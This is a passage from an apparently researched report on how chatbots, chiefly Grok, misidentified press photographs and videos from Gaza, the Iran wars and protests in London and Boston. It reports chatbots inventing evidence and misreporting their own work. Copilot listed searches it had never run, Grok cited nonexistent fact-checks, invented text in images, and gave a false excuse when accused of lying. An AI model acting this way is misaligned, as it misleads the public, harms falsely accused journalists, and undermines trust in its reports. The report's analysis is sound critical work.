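Leading questions may have made errors more likely. A user who asks "is this picture from 2014" gives the model a wrong answer along with the image. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured how far text can override what is visible. They paired each of 499 pictures of odd scenes with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when it received the picture and sentence together, but 84.2% when it described the picture before seeing the sentence and then weighed one against the other.

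The size of that effect depends heavily on the wording. Lai and Huang had a different model write the false sentences for 100 of the pictures, and GPT-5.1 then scored 68% even when it received everything at once. They did not test Grok or use news photographs. A leading question also cannot explain the thread under Sanders's post, where the asker suggested no year and the post itself was about Gaza.

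Political bias may also have caused the mistakes. Berry pointed to a line in Grok's published instructions for controversial questions: "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". Grok may have treated an agency's caption as such a viewpoint, although a photographer's name and a date are not viewpoints. De Diesbach goes further and says Grok has strong biases that match Musk's ideology. All three mistakes helped people who denied there was hunger in Gaza, but that doesn't show a political cause, because any false denial of a picture of hunger there would have helped them.

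### The same mistake in a private chat

AFP also gave the picture of Mariam to Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, and it too said the girl was in Yemen. Le Chat is partly trained on AFP's articles under an agreement between the two companies.

This counts against the idea that Musk's politics or xAI's instructions were the whole explanation, since Mistral is a different company with its own model and instructions. But it is only one answer, and if Le Chat searched the web first, it may have picked up the story from Grok. xAI's instructions could still have made Grok's mistakes more frequent or harder to correct.

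Le Chat gave its answer to journalists who already knew where the picture came from, and nobody accused Caron of anything because of it. Grok posted its answer in a public argument, where Caron's opponents could link to it as the finding of a supposedly neutral checker. Both developers are responsible for a model that states a guess as a fact, and xAI is also responsible for publishing the guess.

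A better model would help in both settings, but an operator that publishes has other options. xAI could require Grok to link to an earlier copy of a picture before publicly calling it old. Grok would have needed a copy of Hana's photograph from 2014, and there was none. This rule would sometimes stop Grok from exposing a picture that really is old, but that seems acceptable because the asker can still search for the picture.

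### How people verify a photograph

Reverse image search tools such as TinEye and Google's image search look for copies of a picture by turning its colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and comparing that with the fingerprints in their databases. Greece Fact Check, in *This Photo Was Taken in Gaza in 2025, Not Iraq in 2014* (2025), used TinEye on Hana's picture and found copies going back to 26 July 2025, the day he took it.

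A copy from 2014 would have proved Grok right. No search engine has indexed everything, so failing to find a copy does not quite prove that Grok was wrong, and verifiers also look for positive evidence. DW traced Hana's picture to a set of eleven that AP had published from the same kitchen. Another picture in AP's archive shows the girl from a different angle. Someone who copies an old photograph from the internet would not normally have the rest of the series.

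Evidence from independent witnesses is stronger still. Alshrafi and al-Qattaa both photographed Yazan, and the Anadolu photographer had done so a few days earlier. World Press Photo's *Witnessing Gaza* (2026) includes a picture of him that Saher Alghorra took for the New York Times in the same camp on 19 July. If the story about Yemen were true, photographers for four separate news organisations would all have given the same false place and year for their pictures of the same boy.

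Verifiers also compare buildings, signs, vegetation and other visible details in a picture with maps, satellite images and other photographs. Crowd scenes give them more to compare than a close-up of a child. In August 2025 Israel's foreign ministry alleged that Time magazine had published a staged picture of people waiting for food, and presented a second picture as proof. DW compared the two and found that they showed the same kitchen on different days. Many people in Time's picture held plastic containers, while most in the other held metal pots, and the agencies' records dated the pictures two days apart.

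DW also contacted Anadolu, which stood by its photographer. Photographers can explain what was outside the frame and share unpublished pictures. They have an interest in the answer, so their account is more convincing when other evidence supports it. The people in the picture can sometimes help too, as Mariam's mother did when she spoke to AFP.

The picture file may contain further evidence, called metadata. A camera records the time and its own settings, and an agency adds the caption and credit. World Press Photo, for example, lists the camera model and shutter speed for Alghorra's picture. But anyone with the right software can change ordinary metadata, and a screenshot does not preserve it.

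Signed metadata is meant to solve the first of these problems. Under C2PA, a technical standard developed by camera makers, software companies and news organisations, the camera or publisher adds a signature, which is a code computed from the picture and its data with a secret key. If anyone later alters the picture or the data, the code no longer matches. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but not that the caption was true. The signature is also lost when a platform strips it out or a user posts a screenshot. The fact-checkers who defended the Gaza pictures relied on agency archives instead.

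Lusa estimated that a reverse image search would have taken users a few minutes. The same method also catches fakes. When Poynter (2025) checked pictures supposedly showing Egyptians sending bottles of food to Gaza by sea, a reverse image search found no credible source using them, and two carried Grok's watermark.

Grok answered in minutes, and others had to correct its mistakes. At least eight news organisations in seven countries published checks of these pictures, and there are no reports that xAI paid for any of that work.

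### Tests on press photographs

The Tow Center tested how well chatbots verify photographs. Its researchers chose ten pictures by photographers for major news organisations, showing the kinds of events that often attract misinformation. They asked seven chatbots (Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT) whether each picture was real, and where, when and by whom it was taken. An answer passed only if it gave the right place, date and photographer. Of 280 answers, 14 (5%) passed.

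Most of the 14 correct answers seem to have come from GPT-5, then the newest version of ChatGPT, which was right just over a quarter of the time. If the 280 queries were divided equally among the seven chatbots, GPT-5 answered about 11 of its 40 correctly, and the other six chatbots gave about three correct answers combined. GPT-5 seems to have done better partly because it occasionally ran real reverse image searches, which supports the view that searching by description was a large part of the problem.

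An answer with the right city and day failed if it named the wrong photographer, so the 95% of answers that failed were not necessarily false denials. Many askers on X would have been satisfied with the city and day. The chatbots did best on places, worse on dates and worst on photographers. An early mistake tended to make the rest of the answer wrong. In a picture of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Grok gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach" and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

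The answers about whether the pictures were real are more relevant to Gaza. Every chatbot called at least one of the ten genuine pictures AI-generated, and one of the ChatGPT models did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza, saying that a thorough search had found no trace of it in the press. Copilot invented an investigation of a picture from the earthquake in Myanmar. It listed searches it had not run and metadata that did not exist, and concluded that a John Smith had taken the picture in Moscow. Users who ask a chatbot for evidence as a precaution may therefore get more false information.

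Chatbots do better when the question is only where a picture was taken. The investigative group Bellingcat tested them on its staff's holiday photographs, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that in June 2025 a ChatGPT model beat Google Lens, a standard tool for finding places. In the retest two months later, Bellingcat found Google's AI Mode the most capable. Mountains and street signs help identify a place because they stay where they are, and a model may have learned from many pictures of them. They give little evidence of the year, which was in dispute in all three Gaza cases.

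Dating images remains hard even for systems built to do it. *M4FC* (2025), which introduced a collection of real fact-checks for testing models, found that images were harder to date than to locate. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, freely available models on New York Times pictures without reverse image search. The models named the exact place for 16% to 33% of the pictures, but the exact date for only 1% to 3%. When given three relevant news articles with each picture, every model got at least a third of the places right, but fewer than 5% of the dates. These models are much smaller than Grok, so their scores do not predict how Grok would perform.

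In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran the closest thing to a repeat of the Tow Center's test. In February it began testing Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models on the claims it was checking, once just before it published each article and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. In many of these, a chatbot identified a fabricated or miscaptioned image as genuine, but chatbots still made the opposite mistake too. Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, both before and after Full Fact published the correct explanation.

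Full Fact did not report how many answers were right, so readers cannot turn its count into an error rate or compare it with the Tow Center's 5%. It also used the companies' programming interfaces and often gave the models a link to a post instead of the image itself. OpenAI objected to both choices. Google complained that the Gemini models were out of date and said its website had consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them.

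In the second round of questions, after Full Fact's article appeared, the chatbots often corrected themselves, and in several cases they cited the article. They were relying on a person having already found the source and written it up. Much the same information had been available to Grok in AP's captions in July 2025, but it had still wrongly named Iraq and Yemen as locations.

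## War footage from Iran, 2025 and 2026

Early in a war, people post footage faster than anyone can check it. DFRLab studied how Grok handled such footage in June 2025, when Israel and Iran were attacking each other. It collected Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June and used another language model, GPT-4.1, to identify those about the war. It found nearly 130,000, about 29% of all the Grok posts it counted in those four days. Close to half of them dealt with verification, such as whether a video was AI-generated or old.

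The best-documented case is the AI-generated airport video, which had more than 6.8 million views. The uploader himself tagged Grok, which called the video "likely fabricated", but other users kept asking about it. DFRLab sorted Grok's 312 replies to those users by what they said about the video. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, Grok accepted the video as showing real damage at Tel Aviv's airport in 31% of the replies, or 34% including those in which it accepted the damage but placed it at a different airport.

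Some of Grok's wrong replies attributed the damage in the video to a real missile attack on the airport, which the Houthi movement in Yemen had carried out on 4 May. Others cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" as text in the video, but the only text was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic.

Once the note was up, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. DFRLab gives no percentage for this period, so it is unclear how far the 31% fell. The 67 replies are also weaker evidence of Grok's skill than they look, because Grok was repeating the conclusion of volunteers who had examined the video and written the note. It might have been just as likely to repeat a mistaken note.

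A second fabricated video showed buildings collapsing after an alleged Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Grok said several times that the video appeared to be real, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate about the war but did not show that the video was genuine.

Grok was more consistent about one written claim. A post seen more than four million times alleged that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. Its author had published the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke. In the more than 170 replies that DFRLab examined, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. But Grok called one account "the official account of Iran's military" in one reply and denied it in another. Chopra (2025) reports in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* that NewsGuard found the X accounts of both Grok and Perplexity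 confirming a false claim about Chinese cargo planes.

### Five askers and one screenshot

Someone who wants to promote a fake video needs only one chatbot reply that confirms it, even if most replies do not. If 31% of replies confirm the fake and five people ask independently, the chance that at least one of them gets a confirmation to screenshot is about 84% (1 − 0.69⁵). With two people it is 52%, and with ten it is 98%.

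This assumes that the answers are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because people who ask in the same thread at the same time give Grok much the same material. If Grok confirmed the video 62% of the time for half of the day and never for the other half, the average would still be 31%, but if five people all asked in the same half, there would be only a 50% chance that at least one of them would get a confirmation. But Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute, so the answers were far from identical.

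The calculation matters most for small threads. Under the airport video, nobody needed luck to get a supportive reply, because dozens of replies already confirmed the video and even more disputed it. Michigan Public (2025) quotes one of each: "The video likely shows real damage" and "likely not authentic". Both include "likely", which looks like suitable caution, but a reader who sees only one reply cannot tell that the other exists.

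xAI can tell, since it holds all the replies. It could print under each one how the bot had answered other people about the same post, for example that 60 replies had called the video real and 130 had called it fake. That would take no improvement in the model, and it would make a selective screenshot much less persuasive.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. According to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million on the first day of the war, from a daily average of 1.27 million. On 5 March, Musk encouraged people to use the bot to "fact check and ask questions about any post".

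On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed at least 160 people, most of them young children. The school stood next to a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Later analyses by the New York Times, Reuters, Bellingcat and others suggest that US forces fired the missiles. At the time, some X users claimed that the strike had never happened and the footage was old.

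In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Chandra (2026) tracked Grok's answers to users about one video from the scene. Grok told some users that it showed the aftermath of a Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in December 2014. When one of them asked for proof, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC News broadcast whose footage looked nothing like the video. A user pointed this out, and Grok replied that the crowds, smoke, debris and a silver car "all match exactly". It told other users that the video came from a May 2021 attack on a girls' school in Kabul, and still others, correctly, that it came from Minab.

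When users accused Grok of lying, it said that it was "just updating on verification". The dates do not support this explanation. Chandra describes the correct answer as the last of the three, but that post dates from 28 February and refers to "today's bombing", while the Peshawar and Kabul answers date from 1 March. So at least one user got the correct answer a day before others got wrong ones.

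As in Gaza, the false denials led to accusations against journalists who had published genuine material. Grok said a video from the Spanish news agency EFE was an old clip from Kabul. Ara's *Iranian citizens protest in Tehran against the bombings* (2026), an opinion column, complains that the error kept circulating while Grok's admission of it did not go viral. When a committee representing EFE's journalists protested, it received many insults. Social media users also accused Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE, of publishing a fake image of the destruction. According to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, they relied on Grok, which stood by its mistake for hours and called the media reports a hoax.

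In Germany, the target was the public broadcaster ZDF. The fact-check database CIMPLE Explorer lists a fact-check by the newsroom Correctiv on the claim that ZDF had shown 2014 footage from Peshawar. DW's fact-checkers dealt with a viral post that made the same claim about Peshawar.

The wrong answer thus seems to have varied with the audience, since the Spanish journalists encountered the Kabul story and ZDF encountered the Peshawar one. With so few cases, this may be chance, but it could also be because Grok searched for posts in the asker's language and repeated whichever rumour it found. The Catalan broadcaster 3Cat thought that misinformation on X had shaped the answer about Kabul.

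Much better evidence was available to people who knew where to look. A New Lines Magazine journalist began that morning with the Telegram channels where Iranians share eyewitness videos, and knew within an hour that a strike had hit the school (*Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School*). Members of the European Broadcasting Union's verification network located the school using satellite images, which showed two Revolutionary Guard buildings nearby, identifiable by their signs in Farsi. They then compared the eyewitness videos with the area. The reporter Nilo Tabrizy also matched the building in the disputed video to exact coordinates in Minab. Grok had given a location just as confidently, without any comparable checks that a user could inspect.

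### Real graves and a fake funeral

A few days later, users asked Grok about a photograph of rows of freshly dug graves for the victims of the strike. Researchers have confirmed with satellite imagery that the graves were in Minab. ASL19, the organisation behind the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, reports in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026) that Grok placed them in Jakarta, Indonesia, and gave other users a different explanation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* adds that Google's Gemini also got the location wrong, and that between them the two chatbots placed the graves in Turkey or Indonesia.

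In Full Fact's test outside the public threads, Grok also treated a widely shared, fabricated picture of the same victims' burial as real. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics specialist, told Full Fact that his analysis showed the image was AI-generated. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact found had also described it as AI-generated.

So Grok rejected real evidence of the deaths and accepted fake evidence of them. A bias for or against Iran would not explain both mistakes. People who denied the strike could cite Grok's answer about the graves, and people who wanted to spread the fabricated picture could cite its answer about the funeral.

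### A fire in Glasgow

On 8 March, fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station in Scotland. A Turkish-language account with a verification badge posted a video of the fire, describing it as "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. When a user asked Grok what it thought, Grok answered that the video showed firefighters "tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building" and that this matched reports of damage from Iranian missiles. RTÉ found that this reply later disappeared. Another Grok reply also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, but described it as a residential fire from 2024.

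When another user asked about a photograph of the same fire, Grok repeatedly and wrongly replied that it was AI-generated. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) matched the video to one that the BBC had also used, and traced the photograph to a street near the station. Grok has since apologised for misidentifying the video.

Asking other chatbots for a second opinion did not help. When Full Fact asked ChatGPT about the Glasgow video, it said that the Israeli outlet N12 had posted the footage on 26 October 2024 and that it showed a fire on a named street in Tel Aviv. A Gemini model also dated it to October 2024. Both answers resemble Grok's second answer. Three chatbots agreeing on a year would persuade many people, even though all three may have relied on the same mistaken post, or one may have found another's answer online.

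X paid some of the people posting such material through its creator programme, which rewards views, likes and shares. Early in the war it announced that anyone who posted an AI-generated video of the conflict without saying so would lose these payments for 90 days. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had found one man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted such videos. The new penalty would not have applied to the Glasgow video, which was real footage with a false caption, or to a reply from X's own chatbot that confirmed the caption.

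### Comparing pictures with the news

Grok's most persistent error of the war was to misidentify a real video of flames running along drainage canals beside a Tehran road after Israeli strikes. It told users that the video showed the Skirball Fire, which burned beside a Los Angeles motorway in 2017. Users added a Community Note to the reply and sent Grok footage of the 2017 fire for comparison. Bier then told Grok in the thread to "revise your understanding based on the Community Note". Grok replied that it had checked its sources again, that the clip still matched the Californian fire, and that the Persian road signs had been edited.

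Bier's intervention shows how little anyone can achieve by arguing with the bot in a thread. He was a senior manager of the platform and had the right answer and a note to support it, but he had no more success than the other users. To correct the public record, he would have had to use powers they lack, such as having the reply removed or labelled.

Grok justified its refusal by writing that there were "no verified reports" of the exact scene in the video. Its other replies contain similar reasoning. It questioned the Minab footage partly because, it wrote, only Iranian state media had reported the strike. It accepted the video of the Glasgow fire as showing Tel Aviv because it was consistent with reports of missile damage there. In June 2025, it had cited news reports of real strikes to defend the footage of collapsing buildings.

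Judging by the reasons given in all these replies, the bot treats a picture as real if it resembles press reports and as fake or old if it doesn't, though a chatbot's stated reasons don't always reflect how it reached its answer. This test works tolerably well once reporters have covered an event in detail, but in the first hours it can lead the bot to accept fakes and dismiss real footage. Someone can base a fake on the headlines, as the maker of the Tel Aviv video may have done. When a witness films something new, there are no reports to match, and the bot may attribute the footage to an older event, as it did with the photographs from Gaza.

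A more cautious bot would treat the absence of reports as a reason to wait. Grok was capable of this in 2025, when it gave more than 170 replies about General Qaani that in effect said "too early to tell".

### How the question changes the answer

ASL19 collected further mistakes from the first weeks of the 2026 war. One widely shared AI-generated video showed a barrage of missiles that made no sound as they struck. In English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. In Arabic, it said the video came from Gaza and had nothing to do with Iran. Grok also misidentified old footage of an Israeli strike in Gaza as recent footage from Tehran. Pro-government Iranian accounts had presented that footage as damage in Israel.

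Alex Mahadevan, director of the Poynter Institute's media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok's answers about what an image shows are guesses based partly on the wording of the question. Asking in different languages can therefore produce different answers. He advises users to avoid asking "Is this real?" and to ask only what is directly visible, such as vehicles, landmarks or text, and which details are too blurry to identify.

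This advice is sensible, but in two of ASL19's and DFRLab's cases Grok answered even narrow questions wrongly. Pro-government accounts circulated an AI-generated picture of a missile with an added message about "Epstein Island victims". When users asked Grok only to read the message, it answered "Death to Israel", which did not appear in the circulated picture. It had also invented the text it reported from the airport video. In both cases the invented words would suit a typical image of that kind, and a user who cannot read Persian or Arabic is unlikely to notice the error.

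Mahadevan's advice also puts the burden on the person asking, and few people in a thread will hear it. The operator could apply it for everyone by having Grok answer "is this true?" about an unverified video with a description of what is visible and a list of what still needs to be confirmed.

### When Grok cited a fact-checker

Journalists found these mistakes by looking for them, so the examples don't include replies in which Grok was right. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* looked instead at Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh. There were three on 27 February, the day before the war, 147 on 28 February and 214 on 1 March. By 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times, in 17 languages.

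That is a wide reach for a service that publishes in Persian. Factnameh released 92 fact-checks and investigations during the war, and Grok's replies brought some of the findings to people who would never have visited Factnameh's website. The replies cited in particular its work on the Minab footage, which it had begun to trace in the first hours. Nearly two-thirds of the 560 mentions came in the first two days of the war, when readers most needed a source and there were few others.

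The count does not give an error rate, because ASL19 started from replies that named Factnameh. It did not count wrong answers that named nobody, or right answers that relied on the BBC or Reuters. The 560 citations would be an excellent record if Grok answered 600 questions about footage that Factnameh had checked, but a minor exception if it answered 60,000. On 28 February, users mentioned Grok 1.8 million times, on all subjects, and it named Factnameh in about one reply for every 12,000 mentions. ASL19 also does not report how many of the 560 replies described its findings correctly.

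The Minab replies show that a published check was not enough. Grok cited Factnameh to some askers on the same days that it told others about Peshawar and Kabul. Whether an asker received Factnameh's check depended on what Grok's search returned that time and how much weight the model gave to the check.

ASL19 concludes that fact-checkers should make their work easier for AI systems to find. They can use ClaimReview, a standard set of labels in a web page's code that lets software identify the claim an article examines and the verdict it reaches. They can also check whether their website blocks the programs that AI companies use to read it. In a global survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked these programs, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

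Fact-checkers who want to reach the public have good reason to follow this advice, but doing so means more unpaid work to reduce the mistakes xAI's product makes. If they refuse, Grok may rely on worse sources. ASL19 notes that propagandists are also trying to plant material for chatbots to find. Blocking the bots removes a fact-checker's own articles from the results but not the propaganda.

### Asking again after a correction

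Full Fact's before-and-after test comes closer to showing the effect of a published fact check. Its list has 39 major errors, 33 from the first round and six from the second. Grok appears in 23 of the first 33. Four of those concern the war: the fake funeral, the Glasgow fire, a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia that Grok placed in Tel Aviv, and a fabricated picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

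Only two of Grok's 23 errors recurred in the second round. One was about the power plant and the other about an AI-generated video of a protest over the cost of living. In a third case, Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

This appears to be strong evidence that published checks help. If Full Fact repeated every question and listed every major error, Grok no longer made 21 of its 23 mistakes. In several cases, including a fake picture of burning ambulances in London, Grok cited Full Fact's article, so the cause is fairly clear. In others, it may have found different reports, or it may have given a different answer just because it was asked again, as it often did in the threads. To tell these explanations apart, Full Fact would have needed to repeat some questions before publishing anything on those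 claims.

The test also provides little evidence about the first hours after a video appears. Full Fact asked its first question when an article was nearly ready, after the claim had spread far enough for a reporter to investigate it. Someone who tags Grok under a new video has less information, since Grok usually answers before any Community Note appears, as Bobek and colleagues found.

### Two wars and no trend

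In both wars, Grok's better answers often followed checks that people had already published, including the note on the airport video, Factnameh's articles on Minab and Full Fact's corrections. The Tehran canals were an exception, because Grok rejected the note and the evidence in the thread. A published check therefore made a correct reply more likely but did not guarantee one, and in the first hours there was often no check available.

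The evidence from the two wars cannot show whether Grok improved between June 2025 and March 2026, though xAI released newer models in that period. DFRLab's 31% figure covers replies to one fabricated video over part of one day. The 2026 evidence consists of lists of replies that journalists selected because they were wrong, and a citation count from an organisation that searched for its own name. Neither has a denominator that matches DFRLab's.

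The footage also differed between the two years. Many of the well-known errors in 2026 were false denials of genuine pictures, while the airport video was a fake. AI-generated video had also become more convincing and more common. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said on 4 March 2026 that the war might already have set a record for viral AI fakes in a conflict. A better model may make as many mistakes as its predecessor if the material is harder to judge.

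Researchers could measure progress by asking Grok's public account about a fixed set of new videos, real and fake, at set times after each was posted, and recording which fact-checks were online each time. They could not properly run this test now on footage from Minab or Tel Aviv, because Grok would find the articles that explain it. They would have to agree on the questions and scoring in advance and start in the first hours of the next crisis.

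## Protest videos in London and Boston, autumn 2025

The disputed videos from London on 13 September 2025 and Boston on 18 October were easier to check than war footage, because they showed large crowds in the middle of major cities and other people had filmed the same scenes. But Grok told users that both videos were years old, and people used its replies as evidence that a police force and a television network had deceived the public.

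### London: a statue on Whitehall

On the day of the "Unite the Kingdom" rally in central London, the Metropolitan Police posted a video on X. Its caption said protesters had tried to enter an area of Whitehall that officers were keeping clear to separate two protests. A user asked Grok when and where the footage was from. Grok answered that it appeared to show an anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square on 26 September 2020.

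The user's question suggested no date or place, so its wording cannot explain Grok's mistake. The caption already named Whitehall. If Grok had been right, the police would have been blaming people at the rally for a clash from five years earlier.

Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally didn’t* (2025) reports that a number of social media users repeated the claim, some in very widely shared posts, but does not name them. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute later put the false claim's views at two million, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*. Since Grok's median reply that autumn had 20 views, most of these views probably came from people passing the claim on.

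The police replied the next day to a user who had cited Grok. They wrote that the footage was filmed shortly before 3 pm on the day of the rally, at the junction of Whitehall and Horse Guards Avenue, and that this was "quite obviously not Trafalgar Square". They attached a labelled comparison so that people could check the location.

Full Fact confirmed the location from the video. A statue stands behind the line of officers, and about 18 seconds in, its plinth identifies it as the 8th Duke of Devonshire. The statue is at the junction the police named, about five minutes' walk from Trafalgar Square. It was also there in 2020, so for the date Full Fact relied on the police and on videos of the same spot that other people had uploaded to YouTube the day after the rally. Grok had linked the 2020 date to a protest in Trafalgar Square, so its error about the location left little reason to believe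 the date.

Anyone about to accuse the police could have paused the video and looked up the statue in a few minutes. Correcting the accusation took more work, because the police had to prepare a comparison and answer in public. Full Fact's article appeared on 30 September, 17 days after the rally. xAI could have noticed the problem easily by comparing Grok's replies, many of which gave the correct date. A later Grok reply to one user listed "a prior Grok response" among the sources of the mistake.

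### Boston: a draft note

On 18 October, people across the United States joined "No Kings" protests against President Trump. The organisers estimated that up to seven million took part, 125,000 of them on Boston Common. Before the protests, Republican politicians had called them "the hate America rally", and afterwards some conservatives tried to discredit the attendance figures. At about 11.35 am on the day of the protests, the cable news network MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of the Boston crowd, and the clip soon spread on X.

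The false date came from an AI program, which CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identifies as Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the bots that X allows to propose Community Notes. The bot wrote a note attributing the clip to a 2017 protest in Boston and gave three links as sources. On BBC Verify's live page of 20 October, Copeland, Ma and Malhotra reported that none of the links supported the claim. The shortened web addresses in a screenshot of the note suggest that one led to a Wikipedia article on a "free speech" rally in Boston and another to a Reuters report on No Kings itself.

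A rule against calling anything old without linking to an earlier copy would have prevented this error, as it would have with Grok's replies about Gaza. Whoever built the bot could have added that rule, though it would also have blocked some correct notes.

Human raters, the next safeguard, never approved the note, so X did not display it. But raters had to read the note to rate it, and anyone who could read it could also take a screenshot. Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, told CJR that this was the first case she could remember of a note spreading a false claim by screenshot before it had been fully rated. X could not have prevented this without hiding drafts from raters, but it had put a warning at the top, "Not shown on X. Needs ratings", which was visible in the screenshots.

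### How Grok made the draft look like a finding

Grok repeated the false date to many users. Copeland and colleagues conclude that Grok appears to have taken the date from the draft. Grok later gave another reason, that the clip had "superficial similarities to archived footage", but chatbots' explanations of their own errors are unreliable. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI* (2025) adds that Grok referred to a Community Note and to "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist.

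The screenshot of the draft showed that nobody had approved it. Grok repeated the error and told readers that a note and several fact-checks agreed on 2017, with no sign that all of this might come from one unapproved draft.

It is unclear how the draft note reached Grok. If Grok could read unapproved notes directly, xAI could easily have blocked them, since X records which notes have been approved. This would also have blocked some early notes that later proved correct. If Grok found the claim in users' posts, the problem would have been harder to fix, because the model would have had to identify the quoted note as a draft.

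### From screenshots to a senator

On 19 October, an X account called ThePatriotOasis posted the clip with a screenshot of the draft in the corner. The caption said "analysts" were calling this the biggest fraud in American history and accused MSNBC of wanting to make the turnout look massive. *MSNBC Did NOT Broadcast Old Footage From 2017* (Thompson, 2025) reproduces the full draft. The draft's second half undermines the accusation, because it says the No Kings rally "was indeed a large event with tens of thousands attending", and MSNBC would not have needed old footage to show a large crowd.

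The person behind the account could have noticed this by reading the screenshot to the end. That would have taken almost no time, but it would have meant giving up a sensational post.

The same day, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, reshared a post by the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren that contained the footage. He asked why Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". PolitiFact (2025) asked his office about the claim and received no answer before publication. By 21 October the post was no longer on his account.

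It is plausible but unproven that Cruz relied on Grok. His question cited no source. CJR traces his post to screenshots of the draft note, while That's Nonsense blames Grok's answers, and PolitiFact says only that Grok might have contributed to the misinformation. If CJR is right, Cruz might have made the same accusation without Grok. There is fairly good evidence that the draft misled Grok, and that screenshots of the draft and of Grok's answers misled other users.

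There is no sign that he corrected it, although this would have required only one more post and some embarrassment. That's Nonsense found no correction when it published its article, and neither PolitiFact's update nor CJR's article of 6 November mentions one. Deleting the post stopped new readers from finding it there, but people who had already read it could not learn from the deletion that it was wrong.

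A senator's staff could have checked the date of MSNBC's clip before he posted. Four television stations in the Boston area and one in New Hampshire had shown similar views that day. Thompson found that NBC10 Boston had broadcast aerial footage at 11.15 am, twenty minutes before MSNBC's clip. She also compared the clip with footage of a counter-protest on Boston Common in August 2017. The 2017 crowd had gathered near a bandstand, in a different part of the park from the 2025 crowd.

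Some people thought the clip came from the Women's March of January 2017 instead. The trees were enough to raise doubts about this, because they had far more leaves in October than in January. The two stories about 2017 could not both be true, but someone who remembered only the year may have thought that each supported the other.

MSNBC was slower to defend itself than the London police had been. Its publicist confirmed the date to Thompson by email on 20 October, but the network did not answer PolitiFact. It had the original recording, so it could easily have issued a prompt public statement with the time of broadcast. But relying on such a statement would have been unfair, since MSNBC had done nothing wrong and cannot answer every false claim about its footage.

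### The claim leaves X

Cole's *Case history of a Suzanne Downing lie* describes how the story reached Alaska. Downing, a conservative commentator there, posted a video on Facebook on the morning of 19 October in which she accused MSNBC of showing fake footage. By the next morning users had shared it more than 700 times. Cole, a columnist strongly critical of Downing's work, says Downing gave no source except "awesome people on X".

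Her version made the evidence sound much stronger than it was. She said that "Community notes researchers" had matched the clip to 2017 by reverse image search, and that MSNBC had since deleted it. A bot wrote the note, and Copeland and colleagues searched for several frames of the clip and found no copy from before the protest. ThePatriotOasis had already attributed the same draft to "analysts". Each retelling gave the claim a more respectable origin and made it harder for the audience to discover that nobody had checked it.

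Grok later began to give the right date. Cole writes that it retracted the claim within hours, but That's Nonsense says it took two days. Both may be right, since Grok may have corrected itself in one thread while repeating the error in another. BBC Verify reported the change less than 43 hours after the broadcast, and noted that Grok had started to cite a post by a BBC Verify journalist. Zesty Walnut Grackle also admitted its mistake and published a screenshot of its incorrect note. People who knew the story only from Facebook would not have seen any of this.

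### Los Angeles: a private answer made public

A similar accusation had spread in June 2025, starting with a chatbot that does not post in threads. President Trump had sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. On 9 June, the San Francisco Chronicle published two photographs of troops asleep on crowded floors, and California governor Gavin Newsom posted them to criticise Trump.

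One of the first people to reply to Newsom asked why the pictures were so grainy and attached a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer. Tuquero (2025) reports in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* that the answer placed the troops at Kabul airport during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Citing metadata, the answer dated the picture to 19 August 2021 and added that DVIDS, the US military's online picture archive, had published it three days later.

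Dirks (2025), writing for NewsGuard, traced the Afghanistan story to this user, whose profile described her as a journalist working with open-source intelligence. Her post with ChatGPT's answer received 214,300 views within two days. Other users accused Newsom of passing off pictures from Joe Biden's presidency as a Trump scandal.

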